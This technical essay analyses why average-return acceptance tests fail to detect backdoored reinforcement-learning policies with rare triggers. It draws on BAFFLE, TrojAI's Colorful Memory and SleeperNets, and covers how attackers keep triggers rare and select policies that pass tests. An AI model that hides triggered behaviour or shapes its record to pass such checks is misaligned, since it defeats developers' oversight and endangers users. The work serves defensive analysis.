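# Return-based acceptance testing and rare-state triggered behavior in policies

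## What a return-based acceptance test measures, and a policy that passes it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road with traffic. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is nearly always a neural network. An episode is one run of the policy from start to end, and its return is the sum of the rewards collected along the way.

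Textbooks write such a task as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected discounted return. In testing, people typically set γ to 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *BAFFLE*).

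A return-based acceptance test is the usual way to decide whether a trained policy is fit for use. The tester runs the policy for a number of episodes, averages the returns, and accepts the policy if the average is high enough. The episodes begin from the environment's standard start states with its normal randomness, and nobody tries to make the policy fail.

### Data from strangers, and what a backdoor is

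An agent that learns online gathers experience by acting, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains on a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, often one that someone else collected and put on the internet. In Gong and colleagues' threat model, an attacker alters a fraction of the records and publishes the dataset. A developer downloads it, trains a policy, tests the policy in normal scenarios, finds that it performs well, and deploys it. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers or to the environment.

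What the developer ends up with is a backdoored policy. It behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in what the agent observes, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, define it piecewise:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger is present in } s \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

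Here π_win is a normal, well-trained policy, and π_fail is a policy that makes the agent lose. The definition is an idealization, since a real network only approximates this clean split. The weights of a single network encode both rules, so the code has no "if" statement for an inspector to find. Gong and colleagues express the same idea as an objective with two terms that the attacker tries to minimize together: the backdoored policy's distance from a normal policy on ordinary observations, and its distance from a deliberately bad policy on observations with the trigger. A tester who runs ordinary episodes gets evidence about only the first distance.

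Some triggers are patches of pixels that never occur in the environment, so the attacker has to insert them somewhere between the sensor and the network. An in-distribution trigger is one that the unmodified environment can produce. It depends on conditions that *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes as "exceedingly rare in natural environmental occurrences". An attacker can set up such a trigger in the world, for instance by arranging objects, without breaking into the system.

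Guo and Huang also explicitly assume that the defender can run the policy in a clean environment but cannot access its parameters. Someone running a return-based acceptance test has exactly the same access.

### How people run the test

For a policy trained offline, the test is often its first contact with a live environment. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the procedure plainly: set the agent loose in a running copy of the environment from which the data came, see how much return it accumulates in an episode, and rank agents by their average. If G₁ to Gₙ are the returns of n test episodes, the tester computes

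$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

and compares the result with a reference value.

The test is also available as code in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library. The function, documented in the library's *Evaluation Helper*, runs a policy for a chosen number of episodes and raises an error if the mean reward falls below an optional threshold. An older edition of the documentation gives a default of 10 episodes. The function can return results for individual episodes instead of their mean, but the threshold still applies to the mean.

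In research on offline learning the reference value usually comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its formula:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

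A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In Half-Cheetah, a task where a simulated robot must run forward as fast as it can, the random policy's return is −280.18 and the expert's is 12,135. The best policy that Gong and colleagues trained on clean data for this task had an average return of 4,706, a score of about 40. In AntMaze, another D4RL task, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the fraction of successful episodes.

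Papers evaluate policies over a small number of episodes, and the number varies. Gong and colleagues average over 100, citing D4RL practice, and *Peng's Q(λ)* also uses 100 for AntMaze. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10 episodes for each of four random seeds. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) uses 100 per seed for some diagnostics and 200 for a small gridworld.

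A newer benchmark, *OGBench* (2024), sets five goals per task and measures the average success rate across them. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the OGBench protocol, running 50 episodes per goal (250 in total) at each of the last three checkpoints and reporting the average over all 750. The benchmark also permits fewer episodes, and *Planning as Descent* (2025) runs 20 per goal, or 100 per trained model.

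Some of these totals overstate how much testing any one policy receives. A seed is a separate training run, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one stage of training. The 750 episodes therefore cover three sets of weights, with 250 episodes for each. Pooling makes sense for researchers who want to compare training algorithms, but someone deploying a single network can rely only on that network's episodes, which number between 10 and 250 in these papers.

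There is no agreed protocol for reporting these figures either. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) criticizes the fact that some papers report the final return and others the best return during training, since the latter tends to overstate an algorithm's performance. It proposes a running average over the last part of training. The choice can change a score quite a bit, but it hardly matters for finding a backdoor, since all three numbers summarize returns from ordinary episodes.

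### Colorful Memory

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that backdoors "remain dormant during normal testing". Their report summarizes a multi-year program on detecting and removing backdoors, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency. Colorful Memory, one of the program's environments, illustrates this claim with numbers. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) describe the task and the policies they trained for it in *Backdoors in DRL*, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) provides a public set of clean and poisoned agents for the same environment.

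The task takes place on a grid. The agent starts in a small room that contains one object, either a green key or a green ball. A narrow corridor leads out of the room and ends in a junction, with a key on one side and a ball on the other. The agent has to walk to the object that matches the one in the room. It cannot see the room and the two candidates at the same time, so it needs some form of memory. Ashcraft and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or runs out of time. The wrong object gives no reward. Reaching the right object at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the maximum number of steps, so faster successes get a slightly higher reward.

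The task is colorful because each wall square takes one of six colors at random in every episode. The colors are irrelevant to the task as stated. The main trigger is one particular coloring of nine squares, seven along the far wall and two at the end of the corridor. There are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 ways to color nine squares, so a tester would need millions of ordinary episodes to have a fair chance of encountering the trigger. Since the agent has to pass these squares to finish the task, a backdoored policy will always observe the pattern when it is present. It then walks to the wrong object. This looks like a memory lapse, which is also how an imperfect policy without a backdoor would fail, so a tester who saw a single case might well mistake it for one.

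Ashcraft and colleagues report on 24 clean and 24 backdoored policies, half of them with a smaller network and half with a larger one:

| Policies | Network | Success in ordinary episodes | Mean reward in ordinary episodes | Goes to the wrong object when the pattern is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | small | 100% | 0.91 | 2% |
| Clean | large | 100% | 0.93 | 5% |
| Backdoored | small | 100% | 0.97 | 100% |
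| Backdoored | large | 100% | 0.97 | 100% |

A tester could not tell the two groups apart by success rate, but the backdoored policies have a higher mean reward. Since every policy in the table succeeds, the difference can only come from speed. With the 250-step limit that Ashcraft and colleagues list among their training settings, a reward of 0.97 corresponds to reaching the object in about 8 steps, and 0.91 to 0.93 corresponds to roughly 19 to 25 steps. A buyer choosing by average return would therefore pick a backdoored policy.

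The last column shows that the pattern does not disrupt a clean policy and always reverses the choice of a backdoored one. Ashcraft and colleagues also give mean rewards of 0.92 and 0.94 for these triggered episodes, but on the attacker's scale, which gives reward for the wrong object. The triggered return is 0 under the task's own reward function.

In a larger set of training runs, 310 of 360 poisoned policies reached 95% success on the ordinary task, compared with 90 of 180 clean ones. Ashcraft and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suggest that the extra training the backdoor required may have helped. Clean policies given the same extra training might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that backdoors make policies better.

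Two details of the set-up also limit what the 100% figures can support. First, the table averages over 24 backdoored policies, and only 8 of them have the nine-square pattern as their trigger. Another 8 respond to three squares in the starting room, and the remaining 8 to both patterns together. Three squares allow only 216 colorings, so if the six colors are equally likely, a policy with that trigger should meet it and fail about once in 216 ordinary episodes. Its success rate would still be 99.5%, which rounds to 100% at the two significant digits published. Second, Ashcraft and colleagues do not state how many episodes the success rates for this task are based on.

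### Why the perfect score is no accident

Ashcraft and colleagues selected the 48 policies, keeping only those with a success rate of 100%. Of the 360 poisoned runs, 242 (about two thirds) learned the hidden task to the 95% level. The table therefore doesn't show how often an attempt to plant a backdoor succeeds. It shows that an ordinary training method can produce policies with a perfect record and a working backdoor.

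That is enough for an attacker, who can train dozens of policies, run the buyer's test on each, and deliver one that passes. The failed attempts use computing time, but nobody else sees them. He has reason to test first, since according to Ashcraft and colleagues, a victim who becomes suspicious of a model will most likely discard it, which makes the attack useless.

For the same reason, an attacker has an incentive to use a narrow trigger. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) reports that accidental triggering lowered a backdoored agent's performance in the normal environment, and suggests that an adversary may prefer a backdoor that misses some true triggers to one that fires by mistake. In Colorful Memory, Ashcraft and colleagues' poisoned agents often went to the wrong object when the wall colors were only similar to the trigger, until the training included examples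 with similar colors in which going to the correct object was still rewarded.

Ashcraft and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, and they trained their policies online, in the simulator. In the offline case, an attacker who only supplies a dataset cannot choose which finished policy the developer keeps. The attacker can still train policies on a poisoned copy of the data and adjust it until their ordinary returns look right. Gong and colleagues found that poisoning a tenth of the data lowered performance in ordinary episodes by an average of only 3.4%. How a policy was trained does not change the test, because the developer still averages returns over the same set of episodes.

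A return-based test estimates a policy's mean return over the episodes that the environment normally generates. Whether the policy does something unacceptable in some state is a separate question, and one such state is enough to show that it does. Answering this question also requires a definition of unacceptable behavior, which the reward function may not provide. In Colorful Memory, an agent receives a reward of 0 both for walking to the wrong object and for wandering until time runs out, though the attacker trained only for the first.

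Reese and colleagues found that networks can also develop exploitable weaknesses on their own, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. They call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A policy with a natural trojan can pass a return-based test in the same way as one with a deliberately planted weakness, although nobody chose the natural trojan to pass the test.

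## Why average return carries almost no information about rarely visited states

The expected return that an acceptance test estimates is an average over episodes, but it is also a sum over states, and the sum makes the test's blind spot easier to see. Let N_π(s) be the expected number of times that policy π visits state s in one ordinary episode, and let r_π(s) be the average reward it collects per visit. Then

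$$J(\pi) = \sum_s N_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

Dividing the visit counts by their total gives the visitation distribution, the share of its time that the policy spends in each state. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version in which later visits count for less:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

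A state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. Because the policy never reaches that state, its behavior there doesn't affect the weights of other states either. The policy could therefore do anything in that state without changing its expected return.

Kakade and Langford, writing about training, objected that expected return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", so an algorithm that tries to increase it learns hardly anything from such states. In their example, 50 states are arranged in a row with the goal at the right end, and two of the three actions move the agent left while one moves it right. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to get from the left end to the goal. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) is zero. They point out that zero is a fairly accurate estimate of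 the gradient's size but contains no information about its direction. Similarly, a test can estimate a backdoored policy's mean return very accurately without showing what the policy does in a trigger state.

### The performance difference lemma

Comparing two policies through this sum is awkward because changing a policy's behavior in one state also changes how often it visits other states. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma solves this problem.

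The lemma uses three quantities. The value V(s) is the return a policy can expect from state s onward. Q(s,a) is the same expectation if the policy takes action a first and then behaves as usual. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is therefore what the policy gains or loses by deviating once. For episodes of H steps without discounting, the form that *Beyond No Regret* (2021) derives, the lemma is

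$$J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_c) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_s w_t^{b}(s) \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, A_t^{c}(s,a)$$

where w_t^b(s) is the probability that π_b is in state s at step t. The weights come from π_b and the advantages from π_c. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) still uses the lemma in this role, to split the improvement of a new policy over an old one into the old policy's advantages and the new policy's visitation distribution.

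To prove this, we run π_b and, at every step, add π_c's value of the next state to the reward and subtract π_c's value of the current state. Over the episode, the value terms cancel except for the subtracted value of the start state, which averages J(π_c). The adjusted rewards therefore sum to J(π_b) − J(π_c) on average. Each adjusted reward averages to the advantage of the action that π_b took.

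Now let π_b be a backdoored policy and π_c its clean twin, a policy that acts in exactly the same way outside the trigger states and acceptably inside them. Outside the trigger states, the inner sum is zero, because a policy has no advantage over itself. If T is the set of trigger states, what remains is

$$J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_c) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{s \in T} w_t^{b}(s) \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, A_t^{c}(s,a)$$

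so every term contains the probability of being in a trigger state. For a policy with memory, "state" has to mean the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. A history that contains the trigger then counts as a trigger state from that point on.

In Colorful Memory, the task with the colored corridor, this difference can be very small. Suppose the clean policy earns 0.92 per episode and the backdoored policy earns 0 when the nine squares have the trigger coloring. If all colorings are equally likely, the trigger appears once in 10,077,696 episodes on average, so the backdoor lowers the expected return by 0.92/10,077,696, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The two policies also differ in speed, which changes mean reward by at least 0.04, more than 400,000 times as much.

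### Two policies on one random seed

The lemma covers only the mean. A second argument, called coupling, covers everything else a tester could compute from the same episodes. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses coupling in a proof. If two policies run from the same random seed, their runs are identical until the policies first choose different actions.

Give π_b and π_c the same seed, for the environment's randomness as well as their own. They start in the same state, take the same action, arrive in the same next state, and so on until a trigger state comes up. If none does, the two episodes are identical down to the last action. Whether an episode reaches a trigger state therefore doesn't depend on which of the two policies is running, and the reach probability q is the same for both. In the remaining episodes, a fraction q of the total, the two returns can differ by at most Δ,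 the gap between the highest and the lowest possible return. Hence

$$|J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_c)| \le q\,\Delta$$

Theorists have long used inequalities of this kind for learners that know only part of their environment. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) shows that, for returns between 0 and 1, a policy's return in the real environment falls short of its return in a partly known copy by at most the probability of "escaping" to an unknown state. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly argues that two environments must be similar for a given policy if they agree on the known states and the policy rarely escapes from them. These results compare one policy in two environments rather than two policies in one environment, but the same reasoning applies when trigger states replace unknown states.

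Other bounds use a stricter measure of similarity. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* measures the distance between two policies by their largest disagreement in any state. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that if two policies agree to within ε at every possible history, their expected returns differ by at most BHε, where H is the number of steps and returns lie between 0 and B. By either measure, a backdoored policy that always reverses its choice on the trigger is as far from its clean twin as a policy can be, so these bounds give no useful limit on the difference in return, even though qΔ may be tiny. The bounds also show only that similar behavior everywhere implies similar return. An acceptance test would need the converse, that similar return implies similar behavior everywhere, and backdoored policies are a counterexample.

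### From one episode to the whole record

Suppose the tester records every observation, action and reward in n ordinary episodes. How much can this record differ between the two policies?

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If two random objects can be generated together so that they differ with probability p, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most p. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies this bound to records of runs in a real environment and in a learned model of it. Two runs can first diverge at only one step, so the probability that they diverge at all is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that they first diverge at that step. The distance between the distributions of records is at most this sum.

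For the backdoored policy and its twin, the records of n episodes can differ only if at least one episode reaches a trigger state. The episodes are independent, so the probability that none does is (1−q)ⁿ, and

$$\text{TV} \le 1-(1-q)^n \le nq$$

Any test that uses only this record is a rule for deciding which records to flag. If the rule wrongly flags the clean twin with probability α, then

$$\Pr(\text{flag } \pi_b) \le \alpha + 1-(1-q)^n \le \alpha + nq$$

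The same limit applies to any rule the tester uses, whether it relies on the median return, the worst return, the average of the worst 5% of returns, or a neural network that looks for anomalies in the action logs. If the unmodified environment can never produce the trigger, q is 0 and the test is exactly as likely to flag the backdoored policy as its clean counterpart, however many episodes the tester runs.

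The limit depends on where the record comes from. It doesn't apply if the tester chooses the start states or feeds the network made-up observations. It also doesn't apply if the tester looks at the activations inside the network, since two networks can take identical actions through different internal computations.

Wu and colleagues choose their test cases this way to find out which of several known decision algorithms a trained network imitates, rather than to find backdoors. They note that ordinary runs may miss the situations in which the algorithms disagree, so they search for histories with high disagreement and fix the set before they look at the trained network. On such a set, if the network is within ε of one candidate and all candidates are more than 2ε apart, that candidate is the closest match. The probability of reaching a history doesn't affect this result, because the researchers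 decide how much weight each history gets. But their search requires having all the candidate algorithms written down, and someone testing for a backdoor has no copy of the hidden rule.

### A test of 100 episodes

With all colorings again equally likely, the three-square trigger from Colorful Memory has q = 1/216 and the nine-square trigger has q = 1/10,077,696. For both triggers, the table gives the probability that a test of a given length contains at least one trigger episode. This is also the most that the backdoor can add to the probability of a flag.

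| Ordinary episodes | Three squares | Nine squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.001% |
| 250 | 69% | 0.0025% |

If a test of 100 episodes wrongly flags clean policies, including the clean twin, 5% of the time, it flags the policy with the nine-square trigger at most 5.001% of the time. The limit is about 42% for the policy with the three-square trigger, but a test based on mean return flags that policy far less often.

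To see why, suppose that every successful episode earns 0.97 and that exactly one of the 100 episodes contains the three-square trigger and earns 0:

| Statistic | No trigger episode | One trigger episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median return | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of the five worst returns | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Worst return | 0.97 | 0 |

The mean is still higher than the 0.91 to 0.93 that the clean policies in that study scored. It would drop below 0.93 only if at least five of the 100 episodes failed, which happens in about one test in 9,000 with this trigger. But a single failure completely changes the worst return. In the 63% of tests with no trigger episode, all four statistics are useless.

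### Unreached, diluted or unrewarded

Each term in the lemma is the probability of being in a trigger state multiplied by the advantage of what the policy does there. A hidden failure can therefore leave the average return unchanged or nearly unchanged for three reasons, which require different remedies.

The test may never reach a trigger state. If it doesn't, no statistic will help, and the tester needs more episodes or different start states. Kakade and Langford proposed changing the start states for training. They assume access to a "restart distribution", which lets the agent start from states spread more evenly over the environment than the standard start states.

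States can be rare because of the policy as well as the environment. Kakade and Langford also describe a two-state task in which ordinary gradient training reduces the probability of being in one state from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷, because learning in the other state makes the agent stay there. Something similar presumably happens with failures nobody planted. A driving policy that is good at avoiding skids will rarely skid during a test, so its return provides little information about whether it can recover from one. A trigger like the wall colors is different, because the environment sets the colors before the agent moves and no policy can change how likely the pattern is.

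Dilution is a problem when the test reaches trigger states in only a few episodes. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the trigger lowered returns by between 47% and 65%, depending on the task. If it turned up in 1% of ordinary episodes, the mean would fall by roughly half a percent, and poisoning the data already lowers returns by several times that much in episodes without a trigger. Testers can easily remedy this by keeping the individual returns and looking at the worst ones.

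Looking at the worst returns doesn't help when the reward function doesn't penalize the harmful behavior. If the actions the attacker chose have zero advantage, every term in the lemma is zero, and the trigger could be present in every test episode without changing the mean return. A delivery robot that photographs the documents on a desk and still arrives on time would collect its full reward.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that return can be a poor measure of an attacker's control over a policy. The study tested four backdoor attacks on six Atari games and measured separately how much the trigger lowered return and how often the policy took the attacker's chosen action during triggered episodes. In Space Invaders, one attack lowered return by 78%, but the policy took the chosen action only 23% of the time. Another lowered return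 by 73%, and the policy took the chosen action every time. Someone who saw only the returns would have considered the two attacks about equally serious.

All four attacks substantially lowered the return in every game, though, so the experiments don't include a backdoor that doesn't lower the return. The formula suggests that such a backdoor would pass. Action logs could reveal it, since the coupling limit is loose when the trigger is common, but only if the tester has decided beforehand which actions are unacceptable.

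### When the two policies only nearly agree

Everything so far assumes that the backdoored policy and its clean twin behave identically outside the trigger states. This is never quite true if the twin is the policy the developer would have got without the attack. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, backdoored policies kept between 76% and 100% of a benign model's return when the trigger was absent.

One of their attacks edits the weights of a finished network, taking over one neuron per layer to carry the signal from the trigger to the output. Without the trigger, this path is inactive, and the network has the same expected return as the original network with those neurons removed. The difference in return therefore comes from losing those neurons. They derive an upper bound on this difference for a simplified network with a single hidden layer. Smaller weights on the removed path reduce one term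 of the bound and make the change harder to detect statistically.

The coupling argument also covers such differences. Let e be the probability that the two runs diverge in an episode before reaching a trigger state. The upper bound on the flag rate then becomes α + n(q + e), so a backdoor that also changes behavior outside trigger states may be easier to detect. But to use that difference, the tester has to know how the clean policy would have behaved, and a developer who trained on poisoned data doesn't have that policy.

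We can also make the assumption exactly true by defining the twin as a policy that matches the backdoored one everywhere outside the trigger states, side effects included, and does something harmless inside them. The original limit then holds without the extra e, for any backdoor. However, α is now the probability that the test flags this particular twin. If the twin plays a game at 76% of normal strength, a demanding test may well reject both it and the backdoored policy. But the test would be rejecting them for weak play, and would reject an honest policy with the same record just as often.

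### Estimating return from logged data

Some developers can't run test episodes because they have no simulator and experiments on the real system are too dangerous. Off-policy evaluation, which is meant for them, estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected, usually the same kind that offline reinforcement learning trains on.

One approach, importance weighting, gives each logged run more or less weight depending on how likely the tested policy was to take the same actions. If the log contains no trigger states, there is nothing to reweight. Even when data from another policy do reach a rare state, the method can fail. Kakade and Langford rule it out for tasks like their row of 50 states because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

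The other common approach is to build a model of the environment from the log and evaluate the policy in the model. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) states two conditions for its guarantee. The model must be accurate on some set K of state-action pairs, and the tested policy must have only a small probability of encountering a pair outside K in the real environment. A backdoored policy with a tiny reach probability can satisfy both conditions even when the log contains no trigger states. The estimated return can then be close to correct while carrying as little information about the policy's behavior in trigger states as an average over ordinary episodes. The bound in *Dual-Frontier* has the same property, since it weights each model error by how often runs reach the state where the error occurs.

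Coverage that is good enough for the ordinary environment can be inadequate after deployment, when an attacker decides how often the trigger appears. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) measure coverage in training with a "distribution mismatch coefficient". For every state, they divide the share of time that an optimal policy spends there by the probability that training starts there, and take the largest ratio. A tester can use a similar ratio to compare deployment with testing. If an attacker paints the nine-square pattern on the wall in every episode, trigger episodes become 10,077,696 times as common as they were in the test. The average loss per episode then grows from 9 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.92, the policy's entire return.

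Evaluation on logs from a poisoned source can also rate a backdoored policy above a clean one. In Gong and colleagues' attack, the altered records contain the trigger, a bad action and a falsely high reward. If a developer sets aside part of the downloaded dataset for evaluation, about a tenth of that part will be altered records at the attack's 10% poisoning rate. The evaluation data would therefore cover trigger states and pass a coverage check, but an estimator that uses the recorded rewards would credit the policy for taking the attacker's chosen action.

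None of these works has measured this effect, and its size would depend on the estimator and the weight given to triggered records. In Colorful Memory, triggered episodes score above 0.9 on the attacker's scale and 0 on the task's own, which suggests how misleading such a score could be. A log from a source the attacker never touched would have untampered rewards, but it would probably contain no trigger states.

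## How triggers are kept out of ordinary episodes

The most a tester can learn about a backdoor from a test record grows with nq, and the attacker sets q by choosing the trigger. Published attacks keep q low in several ways. Some leave traces in ordinary episodes, so a careful tester might hope to detect a backdoor without encountering its trigger.

### Two aims, and why a frequent trigger defeats them

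Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, in *SleeperNets*, give the attacker much the same two aims as BAFFLE does, normal behavior without the trigger and bad behavior with it, but measure them differently. Attack success is the probability that the backdoored policy π⁺ takes one chosen action when the trigger is present. For stealth, they compare values instead of actions. The attacker minimizes the average difference in value between π⁺ and a normally trained policy π in the unmodified environment:

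$$\min\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\right]$$

A return-based acceptance test estimates the average of V over the start states, so the stealth aim nearly matches what the test measures. The aim is slightly stricter because it covers every state and also penalizes a backdoored policy for scoring higher than a normal one. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) use essentially the same two definitions in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, though they note that the most relevant notion of stealth can depend on the application.

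A frequent trigger is easier to detect, but a tester who looks only at average return can still miss it. A trigger that appears in every tenth episode and cuts return in those episodes by 63% lowers the average by only about 6%. Detection is more likely if someone looks at individual episodes. If the trigger appears in 1% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes has a 63% chance of including it, and a robot that suddenly throws itself on the floor is hard to miss. To keep that chance below 5%, the attacker needs a trigger that appears in fewer than about one episode in 2,000. Ashcraft and colleagues prefer rare patterns because a frequent trigger almost certainly lowers test performance and makes the victim more likely to see the backdoor before deployment.

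Triggers can also disrupt training if the environment often produces them on its own, because the policy then gets conflicting training signals for the same states from the ordinary data and the attacker's data. The proofs in *SleeperNets* avoid this conflict by assuming that the unmodified environment never produces the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues say the attack can still succeed in practice if trigger states are "sufficiently rare" during training.

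Failures that nobody planted are probably filtered in a similar way. Training tends to correct a failure that noticeably lowers return, and testers tend to reject a policy that still has one, so the failures that remain are mostly in states the policy rarely visits.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Kind of trigger | Example | Reach probability in an untouched environment |
|---|---|---|
| Change made to the observation itself | A white square in the corner of a camera image | Zero, or close to it |
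| Sensor readings that are ordinary one by one but rare together | One reading is high while others that usually rise with it stay low | Above zero, usually unknown |
| Arrangement that the environment can produce | Nine wall squares with particular colors | Sometimes calculable |
| Sequence of an opponent's moves | A series of legal moves in a two-player game | Depends on the opponent |
| Pattern spread over time | Two obstacles that keep pace with a robot | Far lower than for any single moment of the pattern |

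Ordinary episodes can't reveal a trigger that exists only in altered observations, but to alter them the attacker needs access to the signal between sensor and network. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most systems. Placing the pattern in the physical world instead is less reliable, because viewing angle, lighting and camera type all affect what the network receives.

Gong and colleagues use a trigger that sets three velocity readings of a simulated robot to their median values, the least conspicuous values available. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set one reading to its 95th percentile and leave the related readings unchanged. About one time step in twenty has a value at least that high, so checking the range of each sensor would not reveal the trigger. Only the combination of readings is unusual, although *CS-GBA* doesn't measure how unusual.

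*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses states that normally trained policies rarely enter as triggers. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 units to the right. For a two-legged robot, it is a head that leans back more than 34 degrees. These triggers are rare because of how the policy behaves, so a less capable policy might reach them often. A tester with a simulator could also start an episode in one of these states.

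A tester who knows which arrangement in the environment is the trigger can sometimes calculate its probability. Ashcraft and colleagues use a cross of five lava squares as a trigger in a grid where ten lava squares land at random. If all placements on the 11 × 11 grid are equally likely, the cross appears in about one layout in 2,400 if the outer ring of the grid is wall, and in about one in 11,000 if it isn't. The chance that the agent sees it is lower, since the agent may reach its goal by another route. They also use an arrow of three lava squares as a trigger. By the same calculation, an arrow pointing in one fixed direction appears in 2% to 4% of layouts, so a routine test of 100 episodes would contain two to four arrows on average, but probably no cross.

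When the trigger is a sequence of moves, q depends on who else is in the environment. Gong and colleagues describe earlier attacks on two-player games, where the opponent sets off the backdoor with legal moves, and on traffic control, where a malicious car sets it off by speeding up and slowing down. Opponents who don't know the sequence will rarely play it, but an attacker can raise q to 1 just by becoming the opponent, without tampering with any sensor.

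When a trigger is a pattern spread over time, it is harder to say whether it can occur in an ordinary episode. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, which Ashcraft and colleagues adapted, a wheeled robot has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks wander randomly. The trigger is a pair of blocks that stay at fixed angles to the robot as it moves. Random motion can produce this arrangement for a moment but is very unlikely to maintain it. Ashcraft and colleagues leave open whether such a trigger counts as in-distribution for a network with memory. Their own networks have no memory and react to each observation separately, so even a momentary coincidence is a trigger state for them. However, it might last only one step, which may be too short to change how the episode ends.

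### BAFFLE

Gong and colleagues first posted the BAFFLE attack in 2022, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer attacks. They altered 10% of the records in four D4RL datasets. Three of the datasets are for the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2D and Half-Cheetah, and the fourth, Carla-Lane, is for keeping a car in its lane. They trained a policy on each dataset with each of nine offline learning algorithms, which produced 36 backdoored policies.

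The table combines their average losses with the returns of particular policies. The "best backdoored policy" is the one with the highest return in ordinary episodes. A developer who tried all nine algorithms would presumably keep that policy.

| Task | Average clean loss | Average loss with a 20-step trigger | Best clean policy | Best backdoored policy, no trigger | Same policy, 20-step trigger |
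|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 3,559 | 3,578 | 825 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 4,706 | 4,700 | 1,710 |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 64.7% | 3,596 | 3,507 | 1,656 |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 47.4% | 440 | 420 | 379 |

Even the average clean loss of 3.4% overstates what a developer would see. On Hopper, the best backdoored policy scores slightly higher than the best clean one, and on the other three tasks it is at most 5% behind. The trigger is less reliably damaging on Carla-Lane, where it barely affects the best backdoored policy but cuts the runner-up's return from 419 to 216.

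The percentages for triggered losses are relative to a policy trained to do as badly as possible, so a loss of 100% would mean performing as badly as that policy. The averages also include policies too poor to be accepted even without the trigger. One algorithm's Half-Cheetah policy scored −300 without the trigger, which is worse than acting at random and left little room for the trigger to lower its score. On Hopper, the four policies with clean returns above 3,500 lost between 80% and 86% when the trigger appeared.

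A trigger might also do harm simply by corrupting the observation. To check this, Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to clean policies for one step in every 20. The clean policies lost 3.3% on average, compared with 27.4% for backdoored policies under the same conditions, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor.

A trigger does much more damage when it lasts for many steps in a row. In robot episodes of up to 1,000 steps, twenty consecutive trigger steps produce the losses in the table, but twenty single steps spaced 50 apart lower returns by only 28.3% on Hopper, 12.9% on Half-Cheetah and 14.9% on Walker2D. The policy apparently recovers more easily from a single bad action than from a series. An accidental trigger that lasts one step would therefore lower the return far less than an attacker's deliberate one, and a tester could encounter it without noticing any change in the return.

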